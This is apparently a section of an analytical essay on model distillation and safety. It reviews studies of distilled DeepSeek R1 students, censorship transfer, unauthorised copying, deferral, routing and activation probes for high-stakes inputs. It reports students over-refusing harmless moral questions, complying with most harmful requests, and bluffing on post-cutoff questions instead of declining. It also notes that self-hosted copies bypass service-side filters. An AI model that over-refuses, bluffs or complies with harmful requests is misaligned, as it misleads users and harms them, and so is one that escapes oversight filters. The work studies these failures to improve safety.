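|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of text, scored 0 to 100 | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 |
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.91% | 4.46% | 14.40% | 10.50% |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.52% | 82.73% | 15.77% | 32.00% |
| Questions about events after the training cutoff declined | 24.52% | 77.39% | 16.66% | 8.15% |

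The distilled models stayed closest to the instruction-tuned ones in offensiveness, and they did best on privacy. In the privacy test, the prompt listed the personal details of five people and then asked for one person's. When the prompt also included three examples of disclosing such details, the distilled models disclosed them 49.70% of the time, compared with 96.53% for the instruction-tuned models. With three examples of refusal instead, the rates were 5.12% and 22.36%.

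A model can have a low disclosure rate without refusing often. One of the models trained by reinforcement learning disclosed details in 50.5% of cases after the examples of disclosure and refused in only 4.9%, so almost half of its answers did neither. The distilled models refused more often than the instruction-tuned ones, which makes their result more convincing.

They did much worse on harmful requests. The instruction-tuned models responded safely to 80% of them and the distilled models to 20%.

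### What the averages cover

Kini and colleagues report that accuracy on moral questions fell from 59.14% to 52.49% with distillation. The first figure averages five instruction-tuned models, including one with 4 billion parameters that scored 82.2% and has no distilled counterpart. The four models that do have one average 53.4%, so most of the reported loss comes from including the extra model. Leaving it out changes the instruction-tuned models' refusal rate on these questions only from 0.52% to 0.65%.

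The next table pairs each model distilled from R1 with the instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. The first number in each cell is for the instruction-tuned model and the second is for the distilled model.

| Pair | Offensiveness | Stereotyped answers | Harmless moral questions refused | Post-cutoff questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 11.9, 23.3 | 16%, 39% | 0%, 49.8% | 29.1%, 13.5% |
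| Qwen, 7 billion | 32.6, 15.7 | 2%, 2% | 0%, 15.7% | 16.5%, 12.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1, 19.7 | 0%, 1% | 1.1%, 41.1% | 37.0%, 6.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 27.4, 22.4 | 0%, 0% | 1.5%, 21.4% | 24.4%, 0.4% |
| Average of the four | 20.0, 20.3 | 4.5%, 10.5% | 0.65%, 32.0% | 26.7%, 8.2% |

Average offensiveness hardly differs because two students scored about 11 points higher than their counterparts and the other two scored lower. Almost all of the increase in stereotyping comes from the smallest student. This fits the idea that smaller students lose more, but one model is weak evidence.

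The moral questions asked the model to judge everyday behaviour, such as telling a frightened little brother that the dentist was going to hurt him, as "wrong" or "not wrong". Kini and colleagues treat the 32.00% as severe over-refusal, which suggests excessive caution, but some of their other figures fit that explanation poorly. The distilled models' refusal rate fell to 21.4% on average when the prompt told them to disregard human morality, and rose to 56.7% when it included five solved examples. One of the models trained on worked examples refused every question when the prompt had no solved examples and none when it did. Some of these "refusals" may be answers in which the model never reached a verdict.

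The questions about recent events came from the last five months of 2025, after every model's training cutoff. The distilled models declined far fewer of them but got no more right. On average, 14.6% of their responses were correct or contained the correct answer, against 14.8% for their four counterparts, so the share of wrong responses rose from about 58% to 77%. They also declined fewer questions about 2023, which the models could have known about. This resembles the bluffing that Wee and Baghdadi produced by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Larger size did not prevent it, as the 14-billion-parameter student declined only one question in 230.

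Kini and colleagues also measured how much the smallest student's answers differed from those of its instruction-tuned counterpart. On the post-cutoff questions, the KL divergence was 12.27, slightly less than the 13.35 between that counterpart and the same model before instruction training. The student still declined fewer than half as many questions. The researchers say large divergences often accompany large losses of good behaviour, but they present the measure as a warning sign, not proof of a cause.

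### The models that R1's students started from

Comparing a student with an instruction-tuned model reveals damage from distillation only if the student started as that model. According to DeepSeek's model card, only the 70-billion-parameter student started as an instruction-tuned model. The four students that Kini and colleagues tested started as models without instruction training, and two of those models were specialised in mathematics.

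The fall in safe responses from 80% to 20% therefore does not show that distillation removed safe behaviour. These students never received their counterparts' safety training, and they learned about refusing mostly from R1's text. They are therefore better evidence of what a student picks up from its teacher than the students of Budathoki and colleagues, which could refuse before distillation. But Kini and colleagues did not test R1 itself, and if R1 would also have complied with most of these requests, its students may have copied it well.

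*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) evaluates all six students and lists instruction-tuned versions as their starting points, which contradicts DeepSeek's model card. Anyone who relies on the paper's list would conclude that distillation removed safety training that a student never had.

Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, the same size as the student built on Meta's Llama. It gave unsafe answers to 12% of 1,260 automatically generated test inputs, compared with 1.2% for a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini. The result can help someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because they also differ in developer, data and training. Running the same inputs on the instruction-tuned Llama model and the full R1 would have shown whether the student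 lost safe behaviour it had before distillation and whether it moved closer to its teacher's behaviour.

### A student that did not copy its teacher's political refusals

*R1dacted* (2025) describes a large set of politically sensitive prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors and other models answer. This censorship is a good test of what students inherit, because a student that began to avoid the same subjects would very probably have learned to do so from R1.

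In July 2026 CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published such a test on a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave the details on Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT used V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. It then wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about a Chinese subject and one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairs help distinguish reluctance to discuss sensitive Chinese subjects from reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects in general.

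Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ratings. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. Every student's gap stayed within one point of the gap in the model it started from.

Gorlla points out that the result agrees with research on subliminal learning, because the teacher and student did not share starting weights. Several people on the forum objected that the training data were too narrow for anyone to have expected a different result. Gorlla replied that most companies distil for narrow tasks like this one, so the test matches their situation. The amount of data also matters. CTGT used 220 prompts and 176 on-policy examples, according to a passage of its write-up that one critic quoted, while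 Dubiński and colleagues used at least 11,000 examples, even between copies of the same model. Gorlla expects transfer to be most likely when the student is also a Chinese model, and plans to try one from the Qwen family.

It is less clear how much financial skill DeepSeek's model passed on. Gorlla writes that distillation worked well, but his scores are for models that CTGT sells, whose teacher was gpt-oss. The 20-billion-parameter version's score on a financial reasoning test rose from 64.71% to 74.79%. If DeepSeek's students learned much less, the absence of its political habits from them would be less surprising.

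Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported the study and noted that it covers a single pairing of models and did not test prompts that might trigger general safety guidelines. The headline goes further than the evidence, because the student started as an American model that already answered these questions and had no censorship to undo. CTGT did not remove censorship from a model that had it, so the study does not support Semafor's suggestion that other guardrails will be just as easy to remove.

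The same result would be discouraging if the teacher had good habits. A student that learns only finance from a careful teacher would probably keep whatever caution it already had and gain little of the teacher's.

### Small and large models from one developer

Another approach is to compare a developer's small model with its large one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes two such models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for both to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and training the smaller one took a little over a tenth of that.

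If the smaller model refused fewer harmful requests, the cause could be its size, its shorter training or differences in later training. Sharing a developer also doesn't show that the large model taught the small one. R1's students are better for comparison because they share a known teacher, but they differ in more than size. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student started from a general model, and the two smaller Qwen students started from mathematics models.

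Distillation is common, so many comparisons of released models probably involve it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on a site where developers share models, says that developers of leading models widely use it in later training. But a comparison needs the teacher, the data and the starting weights, and developers rarely publish all three. A model used as an undistilled control may itself have been trained on answers from another company's model.

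Outsiders sometimes ask a model who made it to guess which other model it was trained to imitate. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* tested this method by training OLMo-3-32B, an open model, on answers from several other models. When asked casually who it worked for, OLMo named OpenAI in 7 of 8 samples after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in 7 of 8 after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little effect. A model that names the wrong company may therefore have been trained on answers from that company's model, but the lack of such a mistake doesn't rule out training on another model's answers.

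### Unauthorised copies

Companies also distil competitors' models without permission by collecting large numbers of their answers and training on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from authorised distillation and describes the technique as transferring capability "with minimal performance loss". Developers have argued that such copies keep the dangerous abilities but lack the safeguards.

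There are good reasons to expect a distilled model to lose some of its teacher's refusals. Someone copying a model for its programming skill has no reason to collect its refusals, and training on harmless answers can weaken the refusals a student already has. The medical model that Jahan and Sun distilled was less safe than both its teacher and the model it started from.

Training works the same way whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it, so a copy's safety probably depends much more on its starting model and on which answers the copier collected than on the owner's permission. DeepSeek trained its own students of R1, and the four that Kini and colleagues tested still complied with most harmful requests. CTGT's students kept the political openness of the model they started from, although CTGT did not test whether they refused harmful requests.

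Some safeguards cannot pass to a copy because they are not part of the model. When CTGT sent its test prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the service blocked some of the prompts, so CTGT had to run the models on its own machines. Anyone who runs a copy on their own machines also avoids that filter.

A developer could test its claim by distilling its own model as a copier would, using only harmless answers, into an open model with known refusal rates. It could then publish the compliance rates of the teacher, the student and the open model before distillation. A control model trained on the same questions, but with answers written by people, would show how much of any damage came from copying.

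## Students that hand hard or high-stakes inputs to a stronger system

A student with limited capacity can pass some inputs to a stronger system, which may be the teacher, another model or a person, instead of learning to copy everything the teacher does. Researchers call this deferral. The student answers most requests itself, using little compute, and for the rest it needs only enough capacity to recognize that it should pass them on. Like a filter outside the model, deferral protects people only when they use the complete system.

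### When handing over pays

Let $e_S(x)$ be the chance that the student gets input $x$ wrong, $k(x)$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of calling the stronger system. If the student answers, the expected cost of its mistakes is $e_S(x)\,k(x)$. If the stronger system never made mistakes, handing over would cost $c$, so the student should hand over whenever

$$e_S(x)\,k(x) > c$$

Stronger systems also make mistakes, with some chance $e_T(x)$, so handing over really costs $c + e_T(x)\,k(x)$. The rule becomes

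$$\bigl(e_S(x) - e_T(x)\bigr)\,k(x) > c$$

In the following invented examples, a call to the stronger system costs one cent.

| Request | Student wrong | Stronger system wrong | Cost of a mistake | Expected saving | Hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a film for tonight | 30% | 20% | 5 cents | 0.5 cents | No |
| Say whether a share will rise next week | 50% | 50% | $1,000 | Nothing | No |
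| Translate a clause in a contract | 20% | 5% | $100 | $15 | Yes |
| Say whether two common medicines are safe together | 0.5% | 0.1% | $10,000 | $40 | Yes |

A rule based only on the student's chance of error would hand over the questions about the film and the share price before those about the medicines, where the student is almost always right but a mistake could be terrible. A developer therefore needs separate estimates of difficulty and stakes. Estimating difficulty requires a record of which answers were right, while estimating stakes requires someone to judge what a wrong answer would lead to. The imitation loss doesn't include that judgement.

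Routers, programs that choose a model for each request, can confuse difficulty with high stakes. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three routers trained on about 200,000 comparisons of two chatbot answers, 80,000 judged by people and the rest by GPT-4. The routers sent 92% to 100% of very simple coding and arithmetic exercises to GPT-4o, although a small model would have done as well. They sent only 4%, 8% and 48% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. The small model complied with these requests, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent 69% and 10% of the harmful requests to the stronger of their two models. A harmful request can be easy to answer, so a router that has learned only about difficulty has not been trained to treat it differently.

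### Learning when to hand over

A student cannot learn to defer through imitation alone. The teacher answers the difficult questions itself, so its outputs contain no examples of handing a question to a stronger system, and developers have to supply that signal separately.

The simplest signal for when to hand over is the student's own confidence. Under a rule that goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970, the student answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, which depends on how bad handing over is compared with making a mistake. If handing over is always a tenth as bad, the student hands over every input on which it is less than 90% sure. This needs no further training, but a student that has copied its teacher's confidence may be overconfident on the inputs where it is weaker than the teacher. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues instead uses disagreement among its models of the teacher.

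Alternatively, developers can train a router on inputs that both systems have already answered. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes earlier methods whose training labels mark the inputs that the stronger system would get right and the student would get wrong. Developers can add such a router to a finished student without changing the student.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained the student and the deferral rule together. They added one more output to an ordinary classifier, meaning "hand over", and used the loss

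$$-\ln p(y \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\ln p(\text{hand over} \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and the second term counts only when the expert, which could be a person or a model, also gave it. At the lowest loss, the student's output for each answer is proportional to the chance that the answer is correct, and its output for handing over is proportional to the chance that the expert is right. If the student's best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert a 90% chance, the two outputs are about 0.37 and 0.47, so the student hands over.

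Joint training matters most when the student is too small to learn everything. Suppose 60% of questions concern billing, which the expert always gets right, and 40% concern repairs, which it gets right half the time. The student can learn only one subject, which it would answer with 95% accuracy, and it would guess on the other with 50% accuracy. If it trains alone, it learns billing because billing is more common. Adding deferral afterwards gives the system at most 80% accuracy, because the student and the expert each get only half the repair questions right. A student trained to account for the expert's accuracy learns repairs instead, and the system reaches 98% by sending billing questions to the expert.

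In a similar test with artificial data and linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's method beat separately trained models by 6.4 percentage points, but only with a setting that made the student ignore examples the expert already got right. With the standard loss above, the student was still trained to fit every example and did no better than the separately trained models. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a student that can represent any function, which a small student cannot. Later work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), allows several experts and seeks guarantees for restricted classes of models. One such guarantee applies when some student and deferral rule in the class make no mistakes together, which will rarely be true for a student trained on a broad range of tasks.

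With real photographs, the gain from joint training depended on the amount of data. The simulated expert recognised some of the ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the others. Joint training raised the system's accuracy from 62.3% to 70.1% with 2,000 training images, but by an average of only about one point with 50,000. In another test, the expert imitated human annotators who were right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3%, while the separately trained one reached 95.1%, slightly below the annotators alone. But the jointly trained student answered only 52% of the images itself, while the separately trained student answered 79%, so some of the extra accuracy came from using the annotators more.

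Deferral can also make a system worse for particular groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a detector of offensive tweets wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap in error rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert. When the system compared confidence to decide which tweets to hand to the expert, the gap rose to 0.449, even though overall accuracy was good.

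In distillation, the stronger system is usually better than the student at nearly everything, so joint training would push the student to spend its capacity on common inputs, because handing those over would cost the most. The student could then drop rare skills even more readily than an ordinary student. Users would notice the missing skills if the connection to the stronger system failed, or if the student kept an input it should have passed on.

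### Savings and accuracy in chains of language models

A router chooses a model before any answer exists. A chain, often called a cascade, runs the small model first and calls a larger one only if the answer looks poor. If the two models cost $C_S$ and $C_T$ per request and the chain hands over a share $q$, its average cost is $C_S + q\,C_T$. The chain therefore costs less than using the large model for everything only if

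$$q < 1 - \frac{C_S}{C_T}$$

If the large model costs 100 times as much to run as the student, the chain saves money as long as it hands over fewer than 99% of inputs. If the large model costs only 1.5 times as much, the hand-over rate must stay below 33%.

FrugalGPT, an early chain of models from 2023, reported matching the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that FrugalGPT matched GPT-4 on one dataset at a fifth of the cost, and attributes the savings to how well the system recognised when a cheap answer was good enough. A chain that simply accepted more cheap answers would cost just as little but perform worse. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that small models often fail on complex tasks, and that each hand-over then incurs the cost of a complete run of the large model.

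In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the larger model also makes mistakes, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The larger model corrected the smaller one's answer on 12.4% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%. The researchers trained one predictor for each of these events and handed over the questions where the score for a correction most exceeded the score for a new error.

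| Share handed over | Accuracy, by predicted difference | Accuracy, by the small model's chance of error | Cost relative to the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 61.8% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 1.38 |
| 50% | 69.4% | 68.1% | 1.77 |
| All | 68.9% | 68.9% | 2.53 |

Accuracy was half a point higher when half the questions were handed over than when all of them were, a difference of about 13 of the roughly 2,600 test questions. The cost of 2.53 includes running the small model first on every question. The large model alone would cost only 1.53 times as much as the small one, so handing over half the questions costs more than using the large model for all of them. Some of the paper's other numbers cannot be right. In the 50% row, it reports that 55% of hand-overs corrected an error, which would be 27.5% of all the questions, but only 12.4% could benefit. The comparison of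 the two ways of choosing questions is plausible but needs repeating.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built chains from a pool of eight language models and tested them on five sets of questions. Two-model chains were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing three or more models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the others.

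Bouchard explains this with a formula for the benefit of handing over by confidence rather than at random. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the shares of questions that the student and the stronger system answer correctly. Let $A_S$ be the probability that the student's confidence is higher on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, and let $A_T$ be the same probability for the stronger system's right and wrong answers, still using the student's confidence. Averaged over all hand-over rates, the gain in accuracy is

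$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S - \tfrac12\right) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)\left(A_T - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose the student is right 70% of the time, the stronger system 85%, and $A_S$ is 0.8. If the student's confidence is unrelated to whether the stronger system is right, $A_T$ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 points. If both systems find the same questions hard, $A_T$ may also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.5 points because the student hands over many questions that the stronger system also gets wrong. In Bouchard's simulations, a third model helped on four of the five sets when the confidence scores reflected only the current model's mistakes, but stopped helping when they also reflected shared difficulty.

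These tests measure average accuracy on ordinary questions, so savings of this kind are weak evidence of how a system handles a dangerous request that turns up once in 10,000 inputs.

### A million inputs, a hundred of them high-stakes

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are high-stakes. A detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It sends the stronger system 95 high-stakes inputs and 9,999 ordinary ones, about 10,100 in all, and misses five high-stakes inputs. If the student costs one unit per input and the stronger system costs 100, running the student on every input costs 1 million units, and the stronger system adds about 1.01 million, roughly doubling the total. Giving every input to the stronger system would cost 100 million.

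To count the serious mistakes that remain, suppose also that the student would mishandle 20 of the 100 high-stakes inputs and the stronger system would mishandle two. The table includes a weaker detector that catches only 43%, for reasons explained below.

| System | Inputs handed over | High-stakes inputs missed | Total cost, in millions of units | Serious mistakes, if missed inputs are typical | Serious mistakes, in the worst case |
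|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| Detector that catches 95% | 10,094 | 5 | 2.01 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Detector that catches 43% | 10,042 | 57 | 2.00 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Stronger system alone | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the detector misses exactly the inputs that the student would mishandle. With the weaker detector, all 20 of the student's mistakes could get through, and the stronger system would add one more on inputs that the student would have got right. Deferral would double the cost without preventing any of the student's mistakes. This case is extreme, but some overlap is likely, because a student that fails to detect the danger in a question is also less likely to answer it carefully.

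About 99% of the inputs handed over are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate determines most of the extra cost. At a hundredth of a cent per unit, the good detector adds about $101 and prevents about 17 serious mistakes, or about $6 per mistake. If only one input in a million were high-stakes, preventing each mistake would cost about $590, which may still be worth paying if the mistake could kill somebody.

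### Do small models know their limits?

A model's internal activations appear to contain information about whether it will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to estimate a model's chance of answering correctly before it wrote anything. A system that used these estimates to choose between models matched the 91.2% accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems at 17% lower cost.

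A sign that a student might be wrong doesn't show whether the stronger system would do better. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined this with two guard models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Guard models classify requests and answers as safe or harmful, and developers often distil large ones into smaller ones to save computation. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the answer describes hiding it in a closet or dumpster. The small model classified the exchange as harmful, while the large one correctly classified it as safe.

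The small model had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. F1 combines the share of harmful cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. An ideal router that used the large model only where it would correct the small one would score 0.81 and use the large model for 5.09% of cases.

Handing over when the small model was uncertain did not identify those cases well, with an average F1 of 0.35. Adjusting the small model's confidence to match its accuracy lowered the score, but the researchers kept the same cut-off, and a different one might have suited the adjusted confidence better. A small network trained on the small model's final internal state reached 0.50 and beat the uncertainty rule on five of the six test sets. Lee and colleagues explain that even a perfectly calibrated small model cannot predict what a larger model will get right.

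### Is danger easier to recognise than to handle?

Deferral saves capacity only if a student can recognise a dangerous input with less capacity than it would need to answer one well. Christiano similarly hopes that learning to defer does not get harder in proportion to the task. The example of a student with room for 200 of 1,000 skills shows why this might hold for hard inputs. The 800 skills it lacks together cover 21.5% of inputs. A single mechanism that recognised "none of my 200 skills applies here" would be useful more often than any one skill, so the student would keep it. If the student handed those inputs to a system that cost 100 times as much to run, the average cost would be 22.5 units per input, compared with 100 if the stronger system handled every input.

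Recognising high stakes is useful much less often. If one mechanism could recognise all 100 high-stakes inputs in the million, it would matter on 0.01% of inputs, and the student would drop it unless developers gave those inputs nearly seven times the usual weight. If the 100 inputs fell into 50 unrelated kinds, each needing its own mechanism, the weight would have to be about 330. Without extra weight, even a mechanism a hundredth the size of a normal skill would fall below the cut-off. The student would then answer dangerous questions as if they were ordinary, and neither its low imitation loss nor its high confidence would reveal the problem.

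*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of how well a low-compute detector works. It counts an interaction as high-stakes if the model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious real-world consequences. The researchers trained probes on artificial examples and tested them on other material, including medical notes and mental-health conversations. The probes used about a millionth of the computation that language models used for the same job. When 1% of low-stakes cases were wrongly flagged, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Both rates are far below the 95% in the worked example, and the real task may be harder because the researchers left out cases whose stakes were ambiguous.

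The probes needed so little extra computation because they read the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model that was already running and had done most of the processing needed to understand the conversation. The researchers report that probes on smaller models, including one with 8 billion parameters, also compared well with medium-sized language models. But a probe can use only what the model represents, so if a student has lost the distinction between an ordinary drug dose and a fatal one, no probe on its activations can recover it.

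The two guard models give a different kind of evidence because their only task is to recognise harm. The small one has an eighth of the parameters and did nearly as well on average, which suggests that much of the task takes little capacity. But Orgad and colleagues found some signs that recognising harmful requests is more entangled with a model's general ability than refusing them is. These results are compatible if most dangerous inputs are obvious and only a minority take much knowledge to spot.

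A student can also make up for missing knowledge by accepting more false alarms. In the earlier garden example, a student that does not know foxgloves are poisonous could still hand over every question about small children and things they might swallow, which takes one broad concept rather than a list of plants. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes catch far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which would suit a first filter. But sending 30% of a million inputs straight to the stronger system would take about 30 times as much computation as running the student, so a monitor that uses less computation than the stronger system would have to check them in between. In their experiments, probes that passed uncertain cases to a language model did better than either method alone for the same amount of computation.

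Adding even 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used also improved the probe considerably. Developers can thus train a separate detector on as many dangerous examples as they like, without using the student's capacity to recognise danger. If the detector reads the original request instead of the student's activations, it can also detect things the student has lost the ability to recognise. It still has to generalise to dangers missing from its training data.

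Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested routers that choose among language models to reduce harmful answers. When the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, their router beat the best single model chosen with hindsight. When they held back whole categories of harmful request for the test, that advantage disappeared. In 82% to 91% of the sets of models they tried, the router sent every unfamiliar request to the same model. This was the model a developer would have picked from the training data without a router. The average rate of harmful answers was still 0.7 to 3.1 points lower than with that model, but Bhatti and Vaddina attribute nearly all of the gain to a better choice of one fixed model.

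They also found that a router can choose a model too early. An assistant carrying out a task may encounter harmful instructions in a web page or file only after the router has chosen. On one collection of such tasks, choosing perfectly at the start would have reduced harm by at most two points, partly because the models already did well. A system that rechecks the stakes before each irreversible step would have more information than one that reads only the opening request.

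### Routing in products

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The passage quoted on Reece's personal blog (2025) includes signs of acute distress as an example, and the switch applies whichever model the user selected. The trade publication The Decoder reported in *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* that OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, which are trained with deliberative alignment, give safer and more consistent answers.

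Later in September, OpenAI began testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system routes each message separately, that a switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when a user asks. The Decoder reported that users otherwise get no notice of a switch, and described the substitute as a stricter model.

Switching distressed users to another model is a decision about stakes, because their messages may be easy to answer fluently. The policy helps if the other model handles these conversations better, but a stricter model may not. In Bhatti and Vaddina's largest set of models, the one that gave the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A person in distress who gets a refusal may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect answer. To judge the policy,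 an outsider would need to know how many distressed users the router misses, how often it switches other users, and how both models answer the same conversations.

Some routing goes in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, warns that the company may redirect requests to GPT-5.2 if its automatic systems take them for risky cybersecurity work. Users of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex would thus get an older model. The purpose is to limit what a malicious user can obtain, and a more competent answer would make the harm worse. If $m$ is the chance that the requester is malicious, sending the request to a weaker model makes sense when

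$$m\,(H_{\text{strong}} - H_{\text{weak}}) > (1-m)\,(V_{\text{strong}} - V_{\text{weak}})$$

where $H$ is the harm a malicious requester could do with each model's help and $V$ is the value of each model's answer to an honest one. If 1% of requesters are malicious, and the stronger model adds 10,000 units of harm for them and 20 units of value for everyone else, the two sides are 100 and about 20, so the weaker model is the better choice. The benefit disappears if the weaker model can do the harmful task just as well and merely refuses less often, as the small model did in the tests by Kassem and colleagues.

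This policy can hurt honest users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that its classifiers may affect legitimate security work, and lets researchers and teams who need more capable or permissive models apply for access. If a hospital's network engineer asks for help while an intruder is inside the system, a wrong answer could endanger patients. The rule for high-stakes inputs would send the request to the best model available, but a filter for cyber misuse might send it to a weaker one. A router that reads only the text cannot reliably decide which model should get the request, because the intruder might send a similar one. Checking who the user is can help the router decide, but only if the user applied for access before the emergency.
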